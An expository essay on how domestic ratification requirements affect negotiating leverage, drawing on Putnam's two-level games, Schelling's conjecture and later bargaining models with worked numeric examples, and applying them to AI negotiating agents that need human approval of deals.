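# Ratification requirements as bargaining leverage, in diplomacy and for AI negotiating agents

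## How approval at home enters a negotiation

In the study of negotiation, ratification means any decision at home, formal or informal, that a negotiated deal needs before it can take effect. A legislature ratifies a treaty by voting for it, union members ratify a wage contract that their officials have bargained, and shareholders ratify a merger that the board has signed. These ratifiers seldom take part in the talks, but both negotiators bargain with them in mind.

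A ratification requirement seems like a handicap, since a negotiator who cannot promise a result has less to offer. But it may also help. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede may get better terms because of it, a claim now known as the Schelling conjecture. Nearly all of the few concepts needed to judge that claim come from a single article on diplomacy.

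### Two tables

The American political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a two-level game in which a national leader plays at two tables at once. The leader's foreign counterparts sit at the first. Legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the second, at home. A move that makes sense at one table, such as conceding territory or raising energy prices, may be ruinous at the other. The leader can talk a little differently at each table but has to leave both with the same policy.

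Putnam's leading case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam argued that these governments would very probably not have adopted such policies without the summit, and that the summit would have failed without a faction inside each government that already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end, letting others push him into it.

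Putnam drew on an older theory of labour negotiations, and he meant his account to apply beyond summits, to any two organisations whose negotiators must take a tentative agreement home for approval. Examples include unions and employers, parties forming a coalition, and a finance minister facing a team from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, reportedly said that a two-sided negotiation usually takes three agreements, one across the table and one within each side.

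To analyse the process, Putnam divided it into two stages. The negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then the ratifiers on each side decide separately whether to accept it. In practice the stages overlap. Negotiators sound out their ratifiers before and during the bargaining, and the expectation of a refusal can end the talks without a vote. In the 1980s the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages, and the negotiations collapsed once the public heard of them.

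Putnam uses "ratification" broadly enough to count that collapse as a kind of ratification failure. The most formal kind of ratification is a vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate. Ratification can also be informal, as when the government of an indebted country agrees an austerity programme with the IMF. The country's labour unions have no vote on the programme, but if they withhold cooperation it needs, ratification has failed. Ratifiers don't have to be democratic either. The Japanese military, for example, had a special say over the London Naval Treaty in 1930. Public mood or a union's patience is harder to measure than votes in the Senate, so a negotiator's claims about informal ratifiers are harder to check.

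The model has one formal rule. Both sides must ratify the identical agreement, so neither side's ratifiers can amend it on their own. If one legislature approves a treaty but rewrites a clause, the other country has never agreed to the new text, and the negotiators have to meet again. A changed deal therefore counts as a rejected deal unless the other parties accept the change. (Practice bends this slightly, since legislatures sometimes attach reservations to the treaties they ratify.)

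Ratifiers can only accept or reject the deal as a whole. They choose between it and the no-agreement outcome, meaning whatever each side has if there is no deal, and not between it and a deal they would have liked more. When Congresswoman Lynn Martin explained her support for a compromise tax bill in 1986, she described the choice as one "between this bill and the death of tax reform".

### The win-set in numbers

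The win-set is the set of all deals that the ratifiers would approve in such a vote. For example, X and Y have 100 units to divide, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. X has no ratifiers for now, and its negotiator will accept any share. Y's negotiator needs the approval of ratifiers who have a floor, the worst terms they would accept.

If the floor is 40, Y's win-set is every division that gives Y between 40 and 100 units, and X can get at most 60. If the floor rises to 60, the win-set shrinks to the divisions that give Y between 60 and 100, and X can get at most 40. The pot is the same size and the negotiators lose as much from failure as before, but X would have preferred any of the excluded divisions to any that remain.

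X may have ratifiers too. If they demand at least 45 of the 100 units, they will approve only divisions that leave Y with 55 or less. If Y's floor is 40, the two win-sets overlap, and any division that gives Y between 40 and 55 passes on both sides. If Y's floor is 60, no division passes, because the two floors add up to 105. In general, a deal is possible only when the floors add up to 100 or less, and the remainder is what the two sides can bargain over.

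| Y's floor | X's floor | Y's share in a possible deal | X's share in a possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | 40 to 100 | 0 to 60 |
| 60 | none | 60 to 100 | 0 to 40 |
| 40 | 45 | 40 to 55 | 45 to 60 |
| 60 | 45 | no deal | no deal |

Putnam drew the same result as a line, with X's best outcome at one end and Y's at the other. X's limit stays where it is while Y's win-set shrinks twice. The first contraction removes the deals that were worst for Y and leaves the rest. The second leaves no overlap between the win-sets, so the negotiators deadlock. Neither the line nor the table shows exactly where the negotiators will stop when there is still room between the floors.

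A ratifier who cared only about units would accept 59 of them rather than get nothing, so the floor in the example must reflect something else. It could be a principle, a grudge, a promise to the ratifier's own supporters, or the hope that a refusal will bring a better offer in a second round. Putnam mentions that hope as a possible explanation for Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's position on the Versailles Treaty in 1919, but leaves such strategic voting outside the scope of his article. The omission matters because a floor based on a grudge may hold under more pressure than one based on the hope of a better offer.

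### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three influences on the size of the set of deals that ratifiers would approve, starting with preferences at home. The less the ratifiers lose if there is no deal, the more deals they are willing to refuse. Workers in households with two wages should be more willing to strike than workers whose families live on one, so a union made up mostly of two-wage households has a higher floor for the deals it will accept.

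Preferences are often more complicated than in the 100-unit example, where all of Y's ratifiers want more for Y and differ only over the least they would accept. Other deals divide ratifiers over which direction to take, and that division can make an international agreement easier to reach. Putnam imagines two possible agreements, A and B. Of the ratifiers, 45 percent would accept A but prefer no deal to B, and another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no deal to A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would accept either over no deal. Either agreement would win 55 percent in an up-or-down vote, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other side prefers. If the first group made up 90 percent instead, and the flexible group the other 10 percent, only A could pass, so the more united country would have the smaller win-set.

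Institutions are the second factor, because the voting rule combines the ratifiers' individual floors into a single one. Suppose Y has five ratifiers, whose floors are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 units. If a deal needs three votes, Y's floor is 40. If it needs four, the floor rises to 50, and if it needs all five, to 60, even though no ratifier's preferences have changed. If X insists on 45 of the 100 units, a deal under the four-vote rule must give Y between 50 and 55, and no deal is possible under unanimity. The Senate's two-thirds rule likewise raises the floor for treaties, since 34 of the 100 senators can block one that the other 66 support.

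The third influence is the negotiator's own strategy. To get the Panama Canal Treaty through the Senate, the Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects, which widened the American win-set without changing the treaty. Negotiators sometimes try to shrink their own win-set instead. A union leader who holds a strike vote in the middle of talks shows resolve, but may also stir up members who then refuse a sensible compromise. Negotiators want the other side's win-set to be as large as possible, but they have mixed motives about their own, because a large win-set makes a deal easier to conclude and the negotiator easier to push around.

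The account so far assumes that negotiators have no preferences of their own, an assumption Putnam drops towards the end of his article. A negotiator who dislikes a deal can decline to bring it home for ratification. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the Senate, and of the American public, favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations. President Woodrow Wilson would not accept those reservations, although Britain and France could have accepted them, and the treaty failed. The range of possible deals may therefore be much narrower than the overlap between the win-sets.

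### Involuntary defection

Theorists of cooperation have worried mostly about cheating, in which a party breaks a promise it could keep. Putnam distinguishes this from involuntary defection, in which a party breaks a promise because its ratifiers refused to approve it. For example, during a dispute over textiles around 1970, Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise that he then could not deliver on at home.

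Suppose, in the 100-unit example, that both negotiators believe Y's floor is 40 and settle on 50 each. The floor is actually 60, so Y's ratifiers vote the deal down and both sides end up with nothing, although Y's negotiator has deceived nobody. This requires some ignorance, since negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never sign a deal that was sure to fail. Such ignorance seems to be common. By Putnam's account, the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. It also allows a negotiator who has had second thoughts to blame the ratifiers, and the other side may be unable to tell this voluntary defection from the involuntary kind. Fear of either can be enough to keep a partner from signing.

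### AI negotiating agents

An AI negotiating agent makes, answers and sometimes accepts offers for a principal, the person or organisation it represents. In the test environment that Pan, Lyu and colleagues built for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent can do one of three things each turn: send the other agent a proposal, consult its own user over a private channel, or accept the current offer. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate binding terms in supplier deals too numerous for any human team to handle, according to the PYMNTS trade press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, agents pitched and haggled over books for employees after a short chat with each about what they liked to read. The principal bears the consequences of its agent's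 errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, points out that once a firm has authorised agents to negotiate, their offers, concessions and acceptances directly determine the terms of the contract.

The human behind an agent can exercise control before the bargaining, after it, at both points or at neither. Control beforehand is a mandate, which sets the limits within which the agent may act without asking. Control afterwards means approving the final deal, which makes the human a ratifier. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, allows either. The user can see and approve the exact final purchase, or approve a set of constraints and let the agent close within them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) relied on instructions given beforehand. The company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell,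 what they would buy and at what prices, and their agents then struck 186 deals without once going back to ask. The company notes in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. When a user is present, Pan and colleagues combine the two controls, with guidance at the start and a vote at the end. If the user refuses the deal, the bargaining continues, and if the turns run out, both sides get nothing. If the human exercises neither control, the agent closes on its own guess at what the human would want. Developers have not settled on an arrangement. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was weighing how often an agent should check back with its user, and had explored asking users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules.

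An agent whose human principal must approve the final deal is like Y's negotiator, with a ratifier at home and a floor that the other side may not know. Does the approval step win the principal better terms? And will the other side try to remove it, since a person takes far longer to answer than a machine?

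## The case that needing approval wins better terms

When two sides would each prefer any of many possible deals to no deal, neither can settle the terms by threatening to walk away. Thomas Schelling began with this problem in a 1956 essay that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the 100-unit example without ratifiers, X can declare that Y will get 50 units and no more. But Y may reason that X would rather give up another unit than get nothing, and X can reason the same way about Y. Wherever the talks stand, at least one side would concede more if it had to, and the other side knows it.

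Schelling concluded that the side that can no longer retreat has the advantage. If Y's negotiator cannot accept less than 60 units and X can see this, X gains nothing by waiting for Y to weaken, so X takes 40 units rather than nothing. In bargaining, Schelling wrote, "weakness is often strength". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, then provided a steady supply of examples.

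In one of Schelling's examples of approval at home, the US executive branch negotiates with a foreign government under a law that limits what it may concede, which makes its position visibly firm to its partners. Putnam quotes this passage but cuts a condition from the middle of it, which Humphreys quotes in full in *Strategic Ratification* (2007): it must be evident that Congress will not meet again in time to change the law. Without that condition the argument fails, because the foreign government could ask the executive to go back to Congress for more room. The foreign government must also know about the limit, or it will not give way to it. Schelling also warned that a limit that requires more than the other side can concede risks deadlock.

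In the illustration, the legislature sets its limit before the talks, so the limit is closer to a mandate than to ratification. A legislature that has yet to vote can still accept an attractive offer that an existing law would have ruled out. Putnam applied the argument to future votes, which made it depend on what the other side expects the ratifiers to do.

### Panama and the 67 senators

Putnam argued that the larger a negotiator's win-set appears, the more the other side can push the negotiator around. A negotiator with a small win-set can claim to like an offer and still turn it down by saying, "I could never get it accepted at home." Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called such complaints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". If every negotiator says this, the claim alone can't be very persuasive. The cases that favour Schelling are those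 in which the other side had some independent reason to believe it.

The Panama Canal talks of the 1970s are the standard example. The US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the new treaty acceptable. President Carter wrote personally to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. The Panamanians could check the rule themselves, because the two-thirds requirement is in the US Constitution and no president can waive it. They could also see that hardly anyone in the Senate was likely to object that the treaty gave Panama too little, so every American gain improved the odds of approval and every concession reduced them. Putnam thinks a negotiator can best use hawks at home to win more abroad in this situation. When some ratifiers think a deal is too harsh on the other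 country and others think it is too lenient, as with the Versailles Treaty, a tougher deal may lose as many votes as it gains.

Torrijos had a similar advantage. American officials believed that delay endangered his position and that Panama would most likely be an impossible negotiating partner without him. That gave them a reason to settle sooner and on terms he could survive politically. Both governments therefore used weakness at home as leverage. It is hard to tell from Putnam's account which of them gained more, or what the treaty would have looked like if a simple majority of senators had been enough to ratify it.

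In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a city that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed, Italy's weak government warned that it could lose the coming election unless it got something there. The British negotiator later recalled that the Italians played this card two or three times and that "it almost always took a trick". This is better evidence than a boast from a negotiator who used the tactic, because it comes from one of its targets.

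Putnam gives an American example in which a larger win-set brought worse terms. In 1986, members of the House and Senate met to reconcile their versions of a tax reform. Congressman Dan Rostenkowski had firmer control of the House delegation and could get it to accept a wider range of compromises. The final bill was closer to the Senate's version, which Putnam attributes to Rostenkowski's control. By the same logic, Putnam expected a debtor country's leader with a shaky position at home to get better terms from foreign banks than a secure one. He also expected diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship to have trouble claiming that public opinion limits what they can accept.

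Negotiators facing this tactic can insist that their counterpart secure room at home for concessions before the talks open. They can also refuse to deal with anyone junior, because a head of government has more favours and goodwill to use in getting a deal approved. For the same reason, Putnam suggests that a country concerned only with getting better terms might do well to send a clerk.

### The win-set with a kink

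Telling a partner that the ratifiers at home are hard to please can backfire, because the partner may doubt that they will approve even the deal on the table. A deal that might fail is worth less than a certain one, so the partner will want something extra for the risk. Putnam adds that the partner may pretend to have such doubts to get more.

A skilled negotiator therefore tries to establish both that the ratifiers will certainly approve this deal and that they would probably refuse one slightly worse for them. Putnam calls such a win-set "kinky". Suppose X and Y are dividing 100 units, and X gets nothing if ratification fails. A deal giving Y 60 units is sure to pass, while one giving Y 55 has only a one in five chance. X can have 40 units for certain or gamble on getting 45. The gamble is worth only 9 units on average, so X accepts the deal that gives Y 60. If the ratifiers had a nine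 in ten chance of approving 55, the gamble would be worth 40.5 units and X would do better to take it. Y's leverage comes from the steep drop in the chance of approval, which general complaints about hawks at home do not create.

Before the 1978 Bonn summit, where the other governments wanted the United States to free its domestic oil prices, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn on a personal mission. Carter later explained the political problem to Chancellor Schmidt in a long private conversation. Schmidt came away convinced that Carter could not lift price controls immediately but could do so by 1981. Byrd's visit probably helped because a senator can report the mood of Congress more directly than a president who wants better terms.

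Putnam mentions two other ways to make a kink believable. A negotiator can place it at a conspicuous point such as an even split, which is easier to defend at home than 53 to 47. The negotiator can also let the ratifiers reject a trial agreement, which proves that they won't accept those terms but results in a public failure.

### What a known floor is worth

The 100-unit example shows how much a floor can add when X knows exactly where it is. Suppose X makes one final offer and wants to give away as little as possible. Without ratifiers, Y's negotiator would accept as little as 50 units, perhaps because anything less would look like a defeat, so X offers 50 and keeps the other 50.

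Now Y's negotiator, who wants at least 50, needs the approval of ratifiers whose floor is 40. X's offer has to satisfy both. An offer of 50 does, so Y gets the same terms as it did without the approval requirement.

If the ratifiers' floor is 60, an offer of 50 still satisfies Y's negotiator, but the ratifiers will reject it and X will get nothing. X therefore offers 60 and keeps 40. Y gains 10 units from X without its negotiator having to bluff or bargain for them.

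In general, Y gets the higher of the negotiator's own minimum and the ratifiers' floor, as long as X prefers the remainder to no deal. A ratifier therefore helps a soft negotiator most. A negotiator who would have settled for 20 units gains 20 more if the ratifiers' floor is 40, but a floor of 60 adds nothing for one who would have held out for 70.

Making a final offer puts a negotiator in an unusually strong position, but in real negotiations the other side can often make a counteroffer. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model captures this by letting the sides take turns. X proposes a division, and Y either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, and so on without a fixed end. Suppose each round of delay makes any deal worth 1 percent less to both sides.

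Suppose there are no ratifiers, and let P be the proposer's share. The responder could refuse and propose in the next round, when it would get P itself. Because of the delay, that prospect is worth 0.99P now. The proposer must offer exactly this much, since the responder would refuse less and would accept without being offered more. The proposer keeps the rest, so P equals 100 minus 0.99P, which makes P about 50.3 and the responder's share about 49.7. As the loss from delay shrinks towards zero, both shares approach 50. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that this is one of two classic justifications for an even split, the other being a set of axioms that John Nash proposed in 1950.

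A known floor of 40 for Y's ratifiers makes no difference here either. When X proposes, it already has to offer 49.7 to stop Y's negotiator from waiting, and Y's ratifiers would approve that.

If Y's floor is 60, X has to offer Y 60 whenever X proposes. When Y's negotiator proposes, it can ask for a little more. If X refused, it would get 40 units a round later, worth 39.6 now, so X will accept 39.6 and Y can claim 60.4. Y's negotiator will still accept X's offer of 60, because 60.4 a round later is worth only about 59.8 now. When both sides are patient, so that delay barely reduces a deal's value, Y gets about 60 whoever proposes first. More generally, Y gets the larger of 50 and its floor.

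The table gives Y's share when each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent and when it reduces it by 10 percent. A larger reduction favours whoever proposes first, but the floor works the same way in both cases.

| Y's floor | Cost of each round of delay | Y's share if X proposes first | Y's share if Y proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or 40 | 1% | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| 60 | 1% | 60 | 60.4 |
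| none, or 40 | 10% | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| 60 | 10% | 60 | 64 |

Y gets no more than 60 units. If its negotiator demands 80, X can refuse and offer 60 in the next round, and the negotiator will accept because Y receives nothing without a deal. If Y received 60 units without a deal, the two sides would split only the other 40 evenly, and Y would get 80 in total.

The same reasoning applies to ratifiers on X's side. If only X has ratifiers, a floor of 45 does not change the even split, but a floor of 60 reduces Y's share to 40. When both sides cite opposition at home, as in the Panama talks, only a floor above half of the total changes the division, and a deal can satisfy only one such floor. These results all assume that X knows the floor.

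### Raising the number of votes

If a high floor wins better terms, a group might try to raise its floor by changing its voting rule. For Y's five ratifiers, the floor is 40 if a deal needs three votes, 50 if it needs four and 60 if it needs all five. With patient sides and alternating offers, Y gets 50 units if the deal needs three or four votes and 60 if it needs all five. Going from three votes to four wins Y nothing because it only raises the floor to the 50 units Y would have got anyway.

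Haller and Holden worked out the general argument in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (1997). A large group usually has to bargain through an agent, and a ratification vote gives it some assurance that the agent will bring back a deal it can accept. Haller and Holden showed that requiring a supermajority can also improve the group's bargaining position and win it a larger share of the gains. But they found that this rule creates a risk that a minority will reject an agreement that would have benefited the group.

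In the example with five ratifiers, the negotiators sign a deal under unanimity that gives Y 60 units. If the toughest ratifier wants 65, that one vote blocks a deal the other four wanted. Compared with the three-vote rule, Y gets 10 more units under unanimity if the vote succeeds and 50 fewer if it fails. On average, unanimity is better for Y only if the chance of failure is below one in six.

So far each ratifier has had a fixed floor for Y as a whole. But the members of a group often care mainly about their own part of the deal, and then the other side can play them against one another. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) studied this case with two groups bargaining over a fixed amount. The groups may differ in size, and each has its own threshold for approving the result. Sethi and Yoo found that a group's total share rises with its approval threshold and does not depend on how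 many members it has.

Ravideep Sethi explained the effect of the approval threshold in the Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, a summary for general readers. Suppose the United States is negotiating a treaty with Canada that is good for some states and bad for others. If a simple majority of senators is enough, Canada can propose a treaty that benefits only 26 of the 50 states. Under the two-thirds rule, Canada has to win over 34 states, so it has to concede more.

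A simplified version of such a model shows where both findings come from. Suppose X and Y are groups of 30 people who care only about their own units and lose almost nothing by waiting. The groups take turns, and on each turn one member proposes how to divide 100 units among all 60 people. The proposal needs half the votes in each group. A proposer from X therefore needs 15 votes from Y and can leave the other 15 people in Y with nothing. The proposer has to offer each of the 15 voters what they could expect from waiting for Y's turn, which is one thirtieth of whatever Y gets on its own turn. Together, the 15 get half of that amount. If each group gets T units on its own turn, T equals 100 minus half of T, which is about 67. Y gets about 67 units when one of its own members proposes and about 33 when a member of X does.

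Suppose Y raises its threshold to 20 votes out of 30. X's offer must then satisfy two thirds of the group instead of half. Y's total when it proposes is 100 minus half of X's total, and X's total when it proposes is 100 minus two thirds of Y's. Solving the two equations gives Y 75 units when it proposes and X 50 when it proposes, which leaves 50 for Y. The new rule raises Y's share from 67 to 75 when Y proposes, and from 33 to 50 when X proposes.

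If Y instead had 60 members and needed 40 votes, X would have to buy twice as many votes at half the price each. The total would be the same, so the size of the group doesn't affect it. An earlier version of the work, by Sethi and Yoo (2020), concluded instead that smaller groups extract more, which would give dictatorships an innate advantage over democracies. The two versions may disagree less than they seem to, because a lone ruler is in effect a group that needs unanimous approval, and has no fellow members for the other side to buy off. Either way, the ruler's strength here is at odds with Putnam's expectation that dictators bargain from weakness because they can't point to opposition at home.

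Sethi and Yoo found that a group divides its winnings more equally when the threshold is higher, presumably because a proposal has to satisfy more people. They also found that inequality grows with the size of the group.

### Delegation and the water treaty of 1944

Groups often let a few members shape the deal, as the Senate does with its Foreign Relations Committee. Sethi and Yoo found that this lowers the whole group's share. Members outside the committee know they will never get to write a proposal that favours them, so they have less to gain by refusing and waiting, and they accept worse terms. Delegation also makes the division within the group less equal, although a larger committee reduces this effect.

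Their example is a 1944 treaty in which the United States and Mexico divided the water of the Rio Grande, the Colorado and the Tijuana. The United States got a larger share of the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use. In return, Mexico got more water from the Colorado, which several western states share and which mostly supplied farmers in California. Texas gained from the exchange and California lost.

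The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to the Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Tom Connally of Texas. That may have let Mexico make proposals that pleased Texas at California's expense. But the treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could go in setting states against each other. The Marriner S. Eccles Institute uses the case to illustrate both effects. The case cannot show how large either effect was, because nobody knows what the treaty would have contained under a simple majority or without the committee.

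Cardona and Ponsati (2015), in *Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations*, compared a ratification vote with full delegation, in which the representative can settle the deal without a group vote. They found that the majority prefers full delegation when the group can choose its delegate or set the threshold. This doesn't contradict Sethi and Yoo, whose committee still has to bring the deal back for a vote. The final-offer calculation suggests why the majority might prefer full delegation. If Y can send a negotiator who personally refuses anything below 60 units, it gets 60 without holding a vote. X responds to a firm minimum, and a ratification requirement is only one way for Y to get one. It is useful when the available negotiators are soft, or when X doubts that a tough one will stay tough.

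### Ratifiers who hold out for more

In the calculations with a floor, ratifiers help only if they would really prefer no deal to the one X would otherwise offer. That seems to exclude many important negotiations. After a long war, a legislature might prefer any available peace deal to more fighting. Its win-set then contains every possible deal, its floor is zero, and on Putnam's account, needing its approval should make no difference.

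Humphreys showed that needing approval can still win better terms. In most earlier models, ratifiers vote on a single deal by comparing it with the status quo. In practice, negotiators often resume talks after a refusal. A ratifier who expects a better deal in the next round may turn down an acceptable one, and the other side has to account for that from the start.

The model has two negotiators, who take turns making offers, and one ratifier. A deal takes effect only if the other negotiator accepts it and the ratifier then approves it. If either refuses, the bargaining continues. All three prefer any deal to none, lose from delay, and know what the others want. The talks may cover several issues at once, and Humphreys allows a wide range of preferences, provided that people prefer a mixture of two equally good deals to either one. The ratifier's preferences must also have a single peak along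 the line of sensible compromises between the negotiators, which excludes ratifiers who would rather give in completely to either side than meet in the middle.

In one of Humphreys's examples, applied here to the 100 units, X and Y's negotiator each lose 10 percent of a deal's value with every round of delay. Without a ratifier, X would offer Y 47.4 units, and Y's negotiator, when proposing, would claim 52.6. If Y's side has a ratifier who receives a small cut of Y's share, say 1 percent, and loses only 5 percent with each round of delay, the ratifier refuses the 47.4 units. The ratifier would prefer any cut to none, but a cut of 52.6 units in the next round is worth as much to this ratifier as a cut of 50 now.

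X has to improve the offer. X then expects less from its own turns, so it will accept less on Y's turns. Y's negotiator can therefore claim more than 52.6, which gives the ratifier more reason to wait, and X has to raise its offer again. The offers stop rising when X offers 65.5 units and Y's negotiator claims 69. The ratifier is then just willing to approve X's offer, because 69 units with a 5 percent loss are worth 65.5. When X makes the opening offer, the need for approval raises Y's share by 18 units, even though the ratifier would prefer one unit to a breakdown.

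At this point X is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, because Y's negotiator would have accepted about 62 units and no longer limits what X can offer. Humphreys concludes that a negotiator would do well to promise a patient ratifier a share of the gains.

Patience matters so much in this example because Y's negotiator and ratifier both want more units for Y. When the talks cover several issues, a ratifier can also help by wanting something more extreme. Humphreys varied the ratifier's preferences in a case with two issues, one on which the negotiators disagreed and one on which they wanted the same outcome. The more hawkish the ratifier was on the disputed issue, the better that side's negotiator did. The negotiator did worse when the ratifier differed from them on the other issue, because the other side could win the ratifier's approval with a concession there that didn't help the negotiator.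 Suppose two trade ministers disagree about tariffs but agree on labelling rules. If one minister's parliament strongly prefers different labelling rules, the other minister can win its approval by conceding on labelling, without conceding anything on tariffs.

The general result is that whenever the ratifier likes one negotiator's offers enough to wait for them, that negotiator ends up better off and the other worse off, whichever of them makes the offer. There are two exceptions. In one, the ratifier has no effect because neither negotiator's offer is worth a round's delay to the ratifier, as when the negotiators divide money between themselves and the ratifier gets none of it. In the 100-unit example, a ratifier who gets 1 percent affects the outcome, but one who gets nothing does not. Humphreys argues that many theorists, including Haller and Holden, assumed that people care only about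 their own share, and that such models have understated what ratifiers can do as a result.

The other exception arises when the negotiators are very impatient and disagree about little, so each would accept the other's favourite deal at once rather than wait for their own. A ratifier can then leave both worse off. In Humphreys's example, the proposer's favourite deal is worth 10 points to the proposer and 9 to the other negotiator. A patient ratifier would refuse it and wait for the other negotiator's offer. To get approval straight away, the proposer concedes on an issue the ratifier cares about, but the change hurts the other negotiator badly. The proposer ends with 9.7 points and the other negotiator with 8.3.

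Holding out also works only if another offer can follow. If X can make an offer that is truly final, a ratifier who prefers any deal to none will approve whatever X proposes, so Y loses the leverage. A ratifier who would really reject anything below 60 units for Y would still get Y 60 units.

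## The case that needing approval costs more than it wins

The gains in the last section's calculations with a floor depend on X knowing where Y's floor is. Negotiators seldom know this. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that governments only occasionally tried to assess one another's internal politics, and did it badly. Sceptics of the Schelling conjecture argue that this ignorance, together with what negotiators must give up to win votes at home, can cancel the entire advantage of having a ratifier.

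### Bargaining against an unknown floor

Suppose X knows only that Y's floor lies between 40 and 80 units, with every value in that range equally likely. X makes one final offer, and both sides get nothing if Y's ratifiers refuse it. If X offers s units, it keeps 100 − s. The offer passes if the floor is no higher than s, which has a probability of (s − 40)/40. X therefore chooses s to maximise

(100 − s)(s − 40)/40.

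X's best offer is 70, halfway between 40 and 100. X could guarantee approval by offering 80, but it would keep only 20. Offering 70 gives X a 75 percent chance of keeping 30, which is worth 22.5 on average. Y has the same chance of getting 70, which is worth 52.5. The remaining 25 units are lost, on average, to failed deals.

If X had known that the floor was 60, the middle of the range, Y would have got 60 and X 40. Without ratifiers, a negotiator for Y who insisted on 50 would have got 50. Compared with that even split, needing approval raises Y's average result by 2.5 units, lowers X's by 27.5, and leaves both with a one in four chance of getting nothing. A cautious principal might well prefer a certain 50 to that risk.

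The result depends heavily on how uncertain X is. In the table, the average floor is always 60 and only the range changes.

| Y's possible floors | X's best offer to Y | Chance of approval | Y's average | X's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 60 | 60 | 100% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 to 70 | 70 | 100% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 to 80 | 70 | 75% | 52.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 30 to 90 | 65 | 58% | 37.9 | 20.4 | 41.7 |
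| 20 to 100 | 60 | 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 |

A little uncertainty about the floor helps Y. When X knows only that the floor is between 50 and 70, it does best to offer 70, so Y gets 70 even if its ratifiers would have accepted 50. With a wider range, X would have to concede too much to be sure of ratification, so it offers less and risks rejection. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on X having little idea what Y's ratifiers want.

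These averages also count a failed deal as zero for Y. A ratifier with a floor of 75 would score it higher, because they prefer no deal to 70 units. The calculation suits a principal who wants units and whose ratifiers sometimes reject deals for other reasons.

X may also be able to make another offer after a refusal. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studied a proposer who doesn't know what a veto player wants and cannot commit to future offers. When both are patient, the veto player's private information can largely cancel the proposer's bargaining power. A veto player who expects a better offer soon will refuse the present one, so the proposer has little reason to delay improving it. In the 100-unit example, X would offer close to 80.

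But Ali and colleagues also found conditions under which the proposer does as well as if it could commit to its offers in advance. The proposer starts with an offer that only the veto players with the least to gain from a deal will accept. It can then hold out for better terms from a veto player who refuses, because the refusal shows that this player has more to gain. The strategy requires each veto player to have a favourite outcome and dislike going beyond it, so it wouldn't work on ratifiers who always want more units.

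A proposer facing ratifiers of that kind can also offer them a menu of options. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), the proposer sometimes does best to allow the full range of options, and the veto player then often gets exactly what it wants without any loss of deals. A menu doesn't help when the parties are dividing 100 units, because every ratifier would pick the largest number on it. It is more promising when X doesn't know which kind of deal Y's ratifiers prefer.

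### When both sides need approval

Earlier models of the Schelling conjecture generally gave only one side a ratifier. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave both sides one. When everyone is fully informed and one negotiator has a tough constraint while the other's is only low or medium, the negotiator with the tough constraint gets a better deal than if neither side were constrained, and the other gets a worse one.

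Tarar found that when negotiators have incomplete information, needing approval can hurt a negotiator instead of helping. The two sides may also take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither had needed approval.

Delay can make a ratification requirement lose more for a negotiator than it gains. Suppose X and Y would split 100 units evenly without ratifiers. Y's ratifiers will reject any deal that gives Y less than 60, but X can't tell Y's negotiator from a bluffer whose ratifiers would accept 50. A bluffer would also claim to need 60, so Y's negotiator has to prove the claim by holding out for longer than a bluffer would.

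The bluffer can have 50 units now or 60 later, so a delay deters them only if it reduces the deal's value by at least a sixth. Y's 60 units are then worth no more than 50 were at the start, and X's 40 are worth about 33 at most. Any further delay leaves both sides worse off than they would have been without ratifiers, and leaves Y worse off than a negotiator with easygoing ratifiers, who would have taken 50 at once.

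Y could avoid this loss if X had another way to check the floor, such as a voting rule and a public record of how the ratifiers vote. This is consistent with Tarar's result that incomplete information sometimes, but not always, eliminates the advantage of a tough constraint.

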